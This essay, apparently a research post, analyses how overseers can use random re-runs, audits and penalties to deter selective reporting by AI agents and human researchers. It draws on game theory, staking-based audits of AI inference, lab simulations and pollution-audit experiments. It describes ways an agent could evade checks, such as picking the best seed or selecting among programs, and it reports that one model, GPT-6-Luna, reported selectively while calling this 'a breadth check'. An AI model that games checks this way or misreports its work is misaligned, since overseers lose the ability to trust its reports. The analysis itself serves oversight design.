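Letting the speaker choose is useful here because the listener knows there are exactly two aspects and can set the pass mark accordingly. With 20 independent aspects, the best one would be above two thirds more than 99.9% of the time, so the same rule would accept almost everyone. The pass mark has to rise with the number of aspects, just as the editor's standard has to rise with the number of tests. A receiver who knows reliably how many trials the sender ran can therefore let the sender show its best result, but a receiver who doesn't should choose what to check.

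Glazer and Rubinstein also show a limit on what a single check can achieve. Consider three speakers. One has a justified request. The other two have unjustified requests, each matching the justified one in a single, different aspect. Both dishonest speakers can make the same claims as the honest one. If the listener always checks the first aspect, the dishonest speaker who matches there always gets through. If the listener tosses a coin to decide which aspect to check, each dishonest speaker gets through half the time. Rejecting the request outright stops both, but it also turns away the honest speaker. Whatever the listener does, the probabilities of a wrong decision for the three speakers add up to at least 1.

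Tossing a coin doesn't reduce this total, but it means that either dishonest speaker could be caught. That makes no difference in the model, where a speaker who is caught loses only the request. If speakers lost more than that by being caught, a coin toss could deter both, whereas a fixed check would deter only one.

### Predicting which results will fail

A receiver with many reports to check would like to start with the doubtful ones. The SCORE programme asked both people and machines to predict which papers would replicate. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts predicted correctly about three quarters of the time across 132 replications. The machines did better than chance, but Brian Nosek, one of the programme's leaders, said they would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use machines alone.

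Earlier forecasts by people were about as accurate. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price reflects their combined estimate of how likely that is. Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, and the markets were right about 73% of the time. Surveys of similar experts did nearly as well.

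If experts could predict with 75% accuracy which claims would replicate, checking the claims they doubted would find noticeably more failures than checking claims at random. Suppose half of a set of claims would fail to replicate and the experts are equally good at spotting failures and successes. Of 100 claims picked at random, 50 would fail, compared with 75 of 100 claims that the experts expected to fail. If only a tenth of all claims would fail, the numbers would be 10 and 25. Using the experts' predictions would then find two and a half times as many failures, but three quarters of the claims checked would be sound.

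A forecast that a result will fail to replicate is weak evidence of selective reporting, because expert forecasters also rightly expect many small, honest studies to fail. Forecasters judge what the sender shows them, so a sender who learns what arouses suspicion could search for a result that looks plausible, with a moderate effect and an unremarkable p-value. An overseer may do better to consider how much the sender could have gained from searching. Picking the best seed raises a score far more on a small dataset than on a large one, and a sender cannot easily disguise a dataset's size.

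### Weighing what depends on the result

In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager and colleagues (2021) propose that researchers consider how valuable it would be to know whether a claim is true, how uncertain it is now, how much a replication would reduce that uncertainty, and what the replication would cost. By these criteria, the most doubtful claim isn't always the best one to check.

Suppose a company has two reports from an AI agent. The first has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the company $1 million if it acted on the report. The second has a 50% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost only $20,000. If a check catches 80% of wrong reports, checking the first saves $80,000 on average and checking the second saves $8,000. If each check costs $10,000, only the first report is worth checking, even though the second is more likely to be wrong.

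Sekeres's model applies the same idea to choosing among tests of a single claim. The value of a test is how much it improves the editor's decision on average, so a test that cannot change the decision has no value. For the claim with a 10% prior, suppose the editor will publish if it is more likely true than false. A favourable result from a test with 80% power raises the claim's probability to 64%, so the editor publishes it. A test with only 30% power can raise it to at most 40%, so the editor would reject the claim whatever the result. When tests differ in quality, a purely random draw therefore wastes some of the budget.

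Outside a company, it is hard to measure how much depends on a claim. Citation counts are an imperfect substitute because they measure attention, and a rarely cited trial may decide how doctors treat thousands of patients. An overseer usually has an easier task because it knows which decisions its own reports will inform.

### Keeping every report at some risk

A sender who can predict which reports the overseer will check can report honestly in those and selectively in the rest. Suppose an AI system submits two reports, and the overseer has time to check one. Selective reporting would lower the overseer's payoff by 10 in the first report and by 2 in the second. The system can search for favorable results for only one report, and it gains whatever the overseer loses. Assume that a check always finds selective reporting, and that the system then gains nothing.

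| How the overseer picks the report to check | Where the system selects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first | Second report | 2 |
| A fair coin | First report | 5 |
| The first report five times in six | Either | 1.67 |

Always checking the important report is much better than tossing a coin, but it leaves the other report completely unchecked. Under the last rule, the overseer divides its checks in proportion to what is at stake, so most go to the important report. The system's expected gain from selecting results is 10 × 1/6 in the important report and 2 × 5/6 in the other, where the fractions are the chances that each report goes unchecked. Both equal 1.67, so the system gains nothing by targeting one report over the other.

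If searching for both reports took the system no extra effort and being caught had no further consequences, the overseer would do best to check the first report every time. The mixture is worthwhile when searching takes extra effort or being caught has further consequences, because even a small chance of a check can then outweigh a small gain.

Random checks also show how an agent behaves in general. Suppose an overseer can check 20 of an agent's 100 reports, and it checks the ten with the most at stake plus ten drawn at random from the remaining 90. Each of those 90 routine reports then has an 11% chance of being checked, and one fresh run flags a best-of-20-seeds result only about a third of the time, so an agent that reports the best of 20 seeds in just one routine report will probably not be caught. If it does this in all of them, the average drop across the ten random re-runs will flag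 it over 99% of the time. If it does this in half of them, chosen at random, it will be flagged about 65% of the time. Ten reports picked for looking suspicious would be weak evidence about the other 80, because an agent's worst-looking reports are unlikely to be typical.

Under Sekeres's scheme, the editor commits in advance to the odds of each check and reveals the chosen tests only after the author has submitted. The author knows that any reasonable specification might be tested but cannot prepare for the particular ones that will be. A random-number generator should choose the tests, because an overseer that picks "at random" by judgement may have habits that the party being checked can learn. This matters even more when the overseer is an AI model, because that party may be able to run a copy of it.

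## How often an overseer must re-run

A random check deters a sender only if it happens often enough. The required rate depends on how much the sender gains by selecting, how much it loses if flagged, and how well the check distinguishes selected reports from honest ones.

Suppose selective reporting brings the sender an extra gain g, which it keeps even if a check flags the report. The sender loses L for each flag. The overseer checks each report with probability q, and each check has detection power d and false-alarm rate a.

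An honest sender loses qaL per report on average. A sender who selects gains g but loses qdL. Honesty pays at least as well when the extra loss from selecting, q(d − a)L, is no smaller than g. The overseer therefore needs

q ≥ g ÷ [(d − a)L].

Suppose each of a sender's reports contains four claims. If the sender selects, it reports the best of 20 seeds for every claim and gains 1 in total. The false-alarm rate is 5%, and the detection powers are the same as in the earlier seed example.

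| Check | Detection power | Lowest re-run rate if L = 10 | Re-runs per report | Average penalty on an honest sender | Lowest re-run rate if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh run of one claim | 34% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | None is enough |
| One fresh run of each of four claims | 89% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Four fresh runs of one claim | 52% | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

The single run needs the fewest re-runs, but it costs honest senders almost three times as much as one run of each claim. Four runs of one claim need more re-runs than one run of each and also cost honest senders more.

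At the lowest rate, the average penalty on an honest sender is ag ÷ (d − a), which does not depend on the size of the penalty, L. If the overseer doubles the penalty and halves the number of checks, honest senders face half as many false alarms, but each one carries twice the penalty. Only a check that better distinguishes honest reports from dishonest ones will reduce their average loss.

With L = 3, the single run fails even if the overseer checks every report, because a sender who selects gains 1 and loses only 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 more than an honest one. If the overseer cancelled the gain as well as imposing the penalty, checking 82% of reports would be enough. It could also lower the threshold for a flag so that the false-alarm rate is 10%, which raises the detection power to 52% and makes checking 79% of reports enough. At L = 10, the lower threshold would reduce the required checking rate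 from 0.34 to 0.24 but raise the average penalty on an honest sender from 0.17 to 0.24.

Very large penalties can also make reports too low. If L were 50 and the overseer still checked 34% of reports, an honest sender would do better by reporting half a standard deviation less than it found, because this would more than halve its false alarms.

### Senders who select a little

The rate of 0.12 for one run of each claim deters a sender from selecting all four claims, but not from selecting one. If each selected claim adds 0.25 to the gain, the lowest rates are:

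| Selected claims among the four | Gain | Detection power | Lowest re-run rate if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 36% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 89% | 0.12 |

To deter all of these, the overseer has to check a quarter of reports, which takes an average of about one re-run per report. The other two checks pick one claim at random. Their rates stay at 0.34 and 0.21 however many claims the sender selects, because selecting fewer claims reduces the sender's gain and the chance of hitting a selected claim by the same proportion. Spreading the runs therefore loses its advantage against senders who can choose to select only a few claims, and the single run needs about a third as many re-runs.

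In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) divides the gain from each kind of cheating by how much it raises the chance of failing a check. Qazi calls the largest result the deterrence ratio, and the sender must lose at least that much by failing. In research, the largest ratio may well belong to small adjustments. For instance, if a sender raises every estimate by 0.2 standard deviations, the chance that one fresh run flags a report rises only from 5% to 6.6%. If the gain is proportional to the inflation, the overseer would have to check 65% of reports to make that adjustment unprofitable.

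### An overseer who cannot commit

These rates work only if the sender believes the overseer will stick to them. An overseer who decides case by case whether to re-run is in an inspection game, and will be tempted to stop checking once the sender reports honestly.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, studies this game with drivers and police. Drivers want to speed only if the police are absent, and the police want to patrol only if drivers speed. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. Drivers speed just often enough to make the police indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling, and the police patrol just often enough to make drivers indifferent between speeding and not speeding.

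The same reasoning applies to an overseer. Suppose a check costs the overseer k, and stopping a selected report saves it h. If a share p of reports are selected, a check saves pdh on average, so the overseer is indifferent when pdh = k. The sender is indifferent at the rate derived above. The equilibrium is therefore

p = k ÷ (dh) and q = g ÷ [(d − a)L].

The penalty L affects only how often the overseer checks. Suppose the overseer loses 1 by doing a fresh run and 20 when a selected report gets through, and d is 34%. The sender then selects in about 15% of reports. If the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, the overseer checks 17% of reports instead of 34%, and the sender still selects in about 15%.

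This contradicts the usual economic account of crime, in which larger fines reduce offences. That account treats the chance of meeting the police as fixed. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. In his model, a larger fine reduces speeding at first, but the police then patrol less, and drivers return to speeding as often as before. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect, so paying a sender more for honest reports would not reduce selection either.

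The result doesn't require perfectly calculating players. Tsebelis argues that people who switch to whatever has been working better would end up at the same frequencies. His *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reaches the same conclusion with two more models, though he acknowledges that other models of police and public lead to different conclusions.

Lowering k/d, the overseer's cost for each selected report it catches, reduces selection. If a fresh run costs half as much, selection falls from 15% to 7%. Running each of four claims once costs four times as much as a single run but catches less than three times as many selected reports, so selection would rise to 22%. If k is larger than dh, checking is never worth its cost, and the sender always selects.

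False alarms increase selection because they make checking less worthwhile for the overseer. If rejecting an honest report wastes 5 units of the overseer's resources, selection in the example rises from 15% to 18%. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on the theory of verification, also notes that both sides benefit from avoiding false alarms.

An overseer does much better if it can announce a checking strategy and bind itself to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. In the example, if the overseer commits to checking slightly more than 34% of reports, the sender reports honestly and the overseer loses about 0.34 per report, all from re-runs. Without commitment, it loses 2.9 per report on average, whether it checks or not.

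The overseer can commit to re-runs by setting the budget aside before any results arrive and having software draw the reports and start the re-runs. Qazi makes this point about blockchains, where code imposes the penalty automatically, so nobody has to decide at the time whether it is worthwhile. An AI company can automate checks on its own agents fairly easily. But the sender must be able to see that the commitment is real, and a company can switch off its own software. Publishing the number of checks it carried out each month would make a quiet reduction easier to notice.

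### Paying for verification

Lenders face a similar problem because they can't see how a borrower's project turned out without paying to check. In his 1979 analysis of "costly state verification," Robert Townsend explained why a loan with a fixed repayment suits this situation. The lender needs to check only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, since nobody gains by pretending they can pay. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that checking such claims at random is generally better than checking them all, and that people found to be truthful should be rewarded.

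Both ideas also apply to selective reporting. A sender who wants to look successful has no reason to search for a disappointing result, so the overseer can check only the reports that claim an improvement. If half the reports claim none, this halves the number of re-runs. It would not work for an AI system that has a reason to look weak, such as one being tested for dangerous abilities, because that system could report its worst run.

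Rewards for passing a check work like penalties for failing one. If the sender receives a bonus B whenever a check clears its report, the condition becomes

q ≥ g ÷ [(d − a)(L + B)].

With a penalty of L = 3, the single run could not deter selection, however often the overseer re-ran reports. Adding a bonus of 7 makes it a deterrent at a re-run rate of 34%, the same rate as with a penalty of 10. Honest senders would also gain 2.2 per report on average instead of losing 0.17. A bonus is expensive if the overseer pays in money, but for an AI system it could be extra reward in training. Like a penalty, a bonus lowers selection only if the overseer commits to the re-run rate.

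### Lost trust as the penalty

When the same sender reports many times, the overseer can punish a flag by trusting the sender less in future. Suppose a flag ends the relationship. Each accepted report is worth v to the sender, and after each one there is a probability δ that the relationship would otherwise continue. The sender then compares today's gain with the value of its future reports, and the lowest re-run rate is

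q ≥ g(1 − δ) ÷ {δ[(d − a)v − ag]}.

Suppose g and v both equal 1 and each check uses one fresh run. A sender with a 95% chance of continuing after each report expects to send about 20, and the overseer must check 22% of them to deter selection. A sender with a 75% chance expects to send only four, and it profits from selecting even if the overseer checks every report. Threatening dismissal is therefore a poor way to deter a contractor in the last month of a project.

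Dismissal is also harsh on an honest sender who suffers a false alarm, so Qazi considers probation, a period of lower pay after a failed check. The immediate penalty plus the discounted loss from probation must at least equal the deterrence ratio. If an overseer needs a total penalty of 10, can impose only 3 at once, and the sender discounts the next period by 5%, the loss from probation must be about 7.4. An honest sender checked 34% of the time would spend under 2% of its time on probation. Qazi finds that one step of probation works as well as several, because small improvements at each step give a sender little reason to behave on the lower ones. The scheme fails if the sender can easily return under a new name. An AI agent's record should therefore be kept for the model rather than for each session, because otherwise every new session would start with a clean record.

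A penalty that takes a share of the sender's remaining deposit gets weaker each time it is used. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that run AI models for others and put down a deposit, called a stake, part of which they lose if a check catches them cheating. Suppose the stake is 100, a company saves 2 per task by cheating, and the overseer checks one task in ten and takes 20% of the stake when it finds cheating. The expected penalty is 2 at first, just enough to cancel the saving. After the company is caught once, the stake is 80 and the expected penalty is 1.6, so cheating on any later task is profitable on average.

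Shang and colleagues show that the initial expected penalty must be more than 1 + δcα/(1 − δ) times the saving, where c is the rate of checks, α is the share of the stake taken, and δ measures how much the company values its next period. With δ at 0.95, this factor is 1.04 if c is 1% and α is 20%, but it is 1.4 in the example above. They report that three existing systems fail this test, but the ranges they give for stakes, check rates and savings appear to satisfy it. The problem seems serious mainly where checks are frequent or penalties are large. Taking the whole stake would remove the problem, but a single false alarm would then ruin an honest company. The same problem arises with an AI agent that has already lost most of its autonomy, because it has little left to lose.

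The overseer can also use the sender's record to decide how often to check. Shang and colleagues calculated that checking more often after suspicious signs lowered the rate of checks needed for a company with a clean record from 37% to 14.5%. This works only if cheating produces such signs. A single selected report looks much like a lucky honest one, so the best sign is probably a pattern of results that drop when re-run.

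An overseer could also judge the whole record at once. Suppose a sender writes 100 reports and gains 1 from each report in which it selects. The overseer re-runs ten of them once each and flags the sender if the average drop from the reported result to the re-run is too large. Selecting in all 100 makes a flag almost certain, so a penalty of about 105 is enough to deter it. Selecting in only one raises the chance of a flag by 0.6 percentage points, so deterring it takes a penalty of about 175. With that penalty, an honest sender loses about 0.09 per report on average, half what it would lose if each flagged report were penalized separately.

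### What the penalty means for an AI system

For a person, g might be a publication and L a damaged career. An AI system has no career, so it is less clear what g and L measure.

The quantities g and L have their clearest meaning in training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. g is the extra score that a better-looking result brings, and L is the deduction for a flag. The condition describes which behaviour scores better on average. The system doesn't have to know about the checks or want anything, much as Tsebelis's drivers only need to copy what has worked.

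But a system in training learns from a limited number of attempts, so the frequency of penalties matters as well as their average. With L = 10 and checks on 34% of reports, a selected report is flagged about one time in nine. With L = 1,000 and checks on 0.34%, the formula gives the same average penalty, but only about one selected report in 850 is flagged, which might be too few to discourage selection. An overseer training a system should therefore prefer frequent, moderate penalties to rare, severe ones.

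Training against a check can also weaken it. The system might learn to report honestly, or it might learn to select results in a way the check misses. For example, an agent penalised for picking seeds could pick among programs instead, and re-running with a new seed usually wouldn't reveal this. The overseer's initial estimate of detection power would then be too high. The overseer could notice this by keeping a second kind of check out of training.

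After training, the system's parameters are usually fixed, so it does not learn from having a report rejected. A penalty can then influence it only if it considers the expected consequences, has reasonably accurate beliefs about them, and gives them weight. Any of these conditions could fail. The system may lack information about how often the overseer checks, or may disbelieve what its prompt states about this. It may also end its session before the check happens, in which case reduced autonomy affects only later sessions. That would matter to the system only if its behaviour reflects some concern for what happens to other copies of itself.

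The system may also not recognise its own selective reporting. GPT-6-Luna called its search of the immigration data "a breadth check", though replay showed that it had reported selectively. Threatening to punish selective reporting would do little to deter an agent that doesn't think it is selecting. Penalties in training could still work, since they act on the agent's behaviour, not its account of that behaviour.

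Because of these doubts, an overseer can't just put numbers for g and L into the formula. The overseer can give the system tasks on which every run is recorded, vary the rate of checks, and measure how often the system selects at each rate. The formula is still useful for comparing checks, because d and a depend on the check and the kind of selection. Experiments are needed to find out whether the prospect of a check changes what people and AI systems report.

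### Audits that re-run AI computation

Some systems already use random checks and penalties for AI work to deter a simpler kind of dishonesty than selective reporting. When a customer pays a company to run a particular AI model, the company could save money by running a cheaper model and passing off its answers as the real ones. In these systems, the company puts down a stake, someone re-runs a random share of its tasks, and the company loses some or all of the stake if the answers don't match.

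Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, calculate that the stake in one such design must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If someone checks 5% of tasks and a check misses one false answer in a thousand, the detection rate is 4.995%, so without false alarms the stake must be about 20 times the saving. If they check 1% of tasks, it must be about 100 times the saving. Qazi also finds, more generally, that the required stake is inversely proportional to the rate of checks. A company that saves $1 per task can easily put up $100, but a large saving on a rare task could require more than the company has.

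Yao and colleagues subtract the whole false-alarm rate, as if an honest company risked a false alarm on every task. If false alarms happen only during checks, and 5% of tasks are checked, they should occur at 5% of that rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the published formula gives 25 times the saving, while the condition at the start of this section gives 20 times. The paper's tests produced no false alarms, so the difference did not matter there.

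*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a company caught cheating loses its gain G as well as its stake S. Cheating is then unprofitable if the chance of a challenge is above G/(G + S), which is 9% when the stake is ten times the gain. However, some of the system's random checks, called light audits, cannot take any of the stake, so an overseer should count only the checks that can lead to a penalty when calculating q.

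Re-running an honestly reported computation doesn't always reproduce the result exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips perform many additions at once in an order that can vary. The EigenAI developers removed this variation by fixing the software and requiring the same model of chip. All 10,000 of their test runs then matched bit for bit. No results matched when they compared two generations of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H100.

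TAO allows runs on different chips and accepts answers that differ by less than a tolerance, so a cheat could make small changes without being caught. Yao and colleagues, who developed TAO, tested this by adding errors small enough to pass. When they set the tolerance from the theoretical worst-case rounding error, they changed the output of one language model in up to 2.4% of attempts. They then set it from measured differences between honest runs on different chips. This made the tolerances for language models 100 to 1,000 times tighter, and no attack succeeded, though an outsider might find better attacks.

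The checkers also have to be honest. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, model a data-storage network whose members check one another, a case of the verifier's dilemma. If nobody verifies the members' reports, the only stable outcome in which members don't randomise is that no one stores or checks anything and everyone reports success. Occasionally verifying the members' checks is enough to restore honest behaviour if the penalties are large enough. One of the three works for a company behind the network and another for one of its investors, but the argument doesn't depend on this particular network. An overseer who uses AI agents as checkers could apply it by re-running a small share of their checks itself.

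None of these systems would catch a sender who ran the right model 20 times and reported the best result. Re-execution cannot reveal hidden trials, so d would be no larger than a, and no re-run rate would be high enough to deter this. Qazi proves more generally that, when a check can only pass or fail, no penalty can deter a profitable form of cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing.

However, re-execution could be useful against selection if the seed is fixed in advance, as in EigenAI, where the customer's request fixes it before the company starts work. An overseer could assign an AI agent one seed for each experiment. An agent that tried 20 seeds and wanted to report the best result would have to claim falsely that it came from the assigned seed, and re-execution would expose the claim. If the re-run reproduces honest results exactly, d is close to 100% and a is close to zero.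 With L = 10, the overseer would then have to check only 10% of reports instead of 34%, and with L = 3 it could deter selection by checking a third.

If honest re-runs differ slightly, the overseer should accept only differences much smaller than the usual variation between seeds. Otherwise the agent could pass off a lucky seed as the assigned one. The overseer should also keep a list of the seeds it has assigned, to notice if the agent fails to report an experiment. Assigning seeds doesn't check choices that the overseer cannot fix in advance, such as which program to write or which analysis to run, so the overseer still needs a fresh program, new data or a replay of the agent for those.

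## Whether the prospect of a check changes what is reported

Even if an overseer re-runs results often enough to make honesty the better choice in theory, reporting will not change unless senders respond to the risk of a check. The evidence on whether they respond comes from simulations of competing laboratories, a field experiment with pollution auditors, and the records of drug regulators. Only the field experiment measured a response against a comparison group.

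### Careless laboratories and replication

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat or think about incentives. Each has an effort level e between 1 and 100, representing how careful its methods are. At each step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so more careful laboratories start fewer studies. In the runs where effort can change, every laboratory has 80% power, and a false hypothesis tests positive with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2e). One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

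These rules determine how much each kind of laboratory publishes and how much of it is wrong:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study at each step | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

All laboratories begin with an effort of 75. After each step, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories drawn at random, sometimes with a small random change in effort. Laboratories that put in less effort publish more, so more new laboratories copy them, and effort eventually falls to the minimum even though nobody decides to lower their standards.

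As evidence that something similar happens in reality, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24% and did not rise over that period, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort collapsed anyway. When they fixed the share at 25% or 50%, effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

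To find out why, they built a simpler version in which each laboratory had a fixed false-positive rate of either 5% or 20%. With enough replication, the careful laboratories earned more on average. But the highest earners were careless laboratories that had not had a replication fail, and new laboratories copy the highest earners. The deterrence condition compares average payoffs, so such a penalty would satisfy it. Where only the top performers get jobs, or where a developer keeps only the best-scoring of many versions of an AI system, deterrence may take more checking than the condition implies.

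How laboratories choose papers to replicate probably matters too. According to the published description, they choose at random from the latest million papers. A hundred laboratories publish at most 100 papers a step, so a million papers span at least 10,000 steps, while a laboratory lasts about 100 steps. Once the literature reaches a million papers, only about 1% of them can come from laboratories that still exist, and a failed replication cannot hurt a laboratory that has closed. Even if half of all studies are replications, a typical laboratory will have its own work replicated less than once in its lifetime. The result is therefore better evidence against slow replication of old papers than against prompt checks on people who are still working.

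The replications also get worse as effort falls, because the replicating laboratories use the same careless methods. At the lowest effort, a false claim passes a replication two thirds of the time.

### Random audits in the same simulated world

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, reproduced the simulation and replaced replication with audits of laboratories that were still open. At regular intervals, auditors picked a laboratory with at least 50 papers and examined its whole record. Barnett and colleagues assumed the auditors could tell exactly which findings were false. A laboratory in the worst third had to close.

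Without audits, only 0.2% of simulations avoided a collapse in quality. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised that share to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%.

These results depend on what happens after an audit. In the model, no laboratory anticipates one. Instead, the audited laboratory raises its effort by 5 points, and so do the laboratories it descends from or gave rise to ("parents" and "children"), on the reasoning that they would worry about being next. The researchers chose these increases themselves and then varied them, with one audit every 75 steps:

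| Who raises their effort after an audit | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| Audited laboratories, parents and children, by 5 points | 71.4% |
| Audited laboratories, parents and children, by 1 point | 100% |
| Audited laboratories, parents and children, by 10 points | 9.3% |
| Only parents and children, by 5 points | 42.6% |
| Only audited laboratories, by 5 points | 5.3% |
| Nobody | 0.4% |

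If nobody raises their effort, the audits achieve almost nothing, although they still close a third of the laboratories they examine. If only the audited laboratories improve, the audits fail in about 19 out of 20 simulations. Barnett and colleagues write that improvement in audited laboratories mattered more than improvement in their relatives, but their table shows the reverse. The relatives' improvement probably mattered more because each audit reaches only one laboratory directly but several of its relatives.

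A 10-point rise does worse than a 1-point rise because very careful laboratories publish less, so fewer new laboratories copy them. The audits did not need to close laboratories, since 90% of simulations avoided the collapse without any closures.

The simulation therefore shows what would follow if audits made researchers more careful, but not whether they would. It also assumes that auditors never return to a laboratory they have examined, which in reality would remove that laboratory's reason to stay careful. In the simulation, audits preserved good practice but did not restore it. When the laboratories started with an effort of 50, which gives a false-positive rate of only 7%, every run collapsed despite the audits.

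Barnett and colleagues also report that audits cut the number of false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. Their abstract gives this figure alongside the 1.94% audit rate, but the two come from different simulations. In the simulation behind the false-positive figure, auditors could not recognise false findings and looked instead for visible mistakes, which a quarter of the false papers contained. They carried out one audit every 200 steps, a quarter as often as in the simulation that produced the 1.94% rate. Audited laboratories raised their effort by 1 point, and related laboratories raised theirs by half a point. Only 53% of the runs avoided the collapse. The middle 95% of runs had between 4 and 35 false positives per 100 papers with audits, and between 12 and 42 without.

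The estimated cost of auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health is $15.9 million a year. This appears to be ten times too high on the stated assumptions that an auditor earns $105,000 a year and examines ten papers a month. Each audit would then cost $875, and all 1,824 would cost about $1.6 million. The published figure matches a month of work per paper, which real audits might well take. The estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up and running the system.

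These audits would look for problems such as outcome switching, where a clinical trial reports different outcomes from those in its protocol. They would not re-run experiments, which Barnett and colleagues consider too slow. One project they cite compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their protocols and found outcome switching in 58. Auditors need only the protocol and the article to find this form of selective reporting, which re-running the published analysis would not reveal.

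### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by a private auditor, who measures their emissions. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants.

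Half of the plants kept the ordinary system and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the readings they reported.

For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the least accurate quarter earned a third less per audit than the most accurate half.

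Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings in both groups, without warning the auditors of the ordinary plants. These measurements gave the researchers a way to compare honesty under the two systems. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors under the ordinary system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The false readings tended to sit just under the limit:

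| System | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Reported pollution rose under the reform while actual pollution fell. Auditors' readings were 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed group than in the ordinary group. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the reformed group's emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations,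 while the fall in air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. An accurate report mattered to a plant only if the regulator would act on it.

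Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it directly. The difference therefore cannot come from better auditors joining the reform, or from the extra income, which a firm could have spent on better work for all its clients. An overseer can conclude that a sender's good record under one set of incentives is a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

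### Why the repeat checks cannot take all the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency, so the risk of a repeat check might not be enough to make the auditor honest. Without checks, an auditor could accept both the higher pay and a bribe.

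Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the financial incentive had an effect beyond that of the first year's checks, which carried no stated penalty, though this evidence does not come from random assignment. The repeat readings were still essential, because the researchers could not have measured accuracy without them.

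When engineers had recently checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at its ordinary plants, where the researchers had announced no checks. At plants in the reformed group, where auditors already expected checks, a recent one made no difference. This pattern would be expected if auditors had revised their estimate of the risk of being checked, but Duflo and colleagues call it tentative.

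The experiment is the strongest evidence that a known chance of a re-run can help make reports more honest, but the size of the effect may not carry over to selective reporting. The auditors were inventing readings, and a repeat measurement can expose that much more easily than it can expose a researcher who reports the best of 20 genuine runs. The reform also removed most of the auditors' incentive to please the plant. A journal cannot remove researchers' incentive to report favourable results, because their careers depend on their findings, but an overseer of an AI system often can remove the system's incentive by rewarding it equally for favourable and disappointing results.

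### Data audits of clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration began auditing the doctors who run clinical trials in 1977. Its inspectors compare the data in a drug company's application with the original records. Glick, in *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, states that these audits cut serious deficiencies from 12% to 6% between 1977 and 1989, and that deficiencies also fell over a seven-year period after cancer researchers began auditing one another's trials. He cites no study for these figures, and he was not a neutral judge of data audits, having recommended them since the 1970s.

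The fall may well have been real. Pink Sheet's *FDA Conducted 316 Investigations of Clinical Researchers in 1989* reports FDA officials as saying that the agency carried out 200 to 250 routine data audits a year. If the two percentages came from single years with 200 audits each, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. It would be weaker evidence if someone had picked the worst early year and the best late one.

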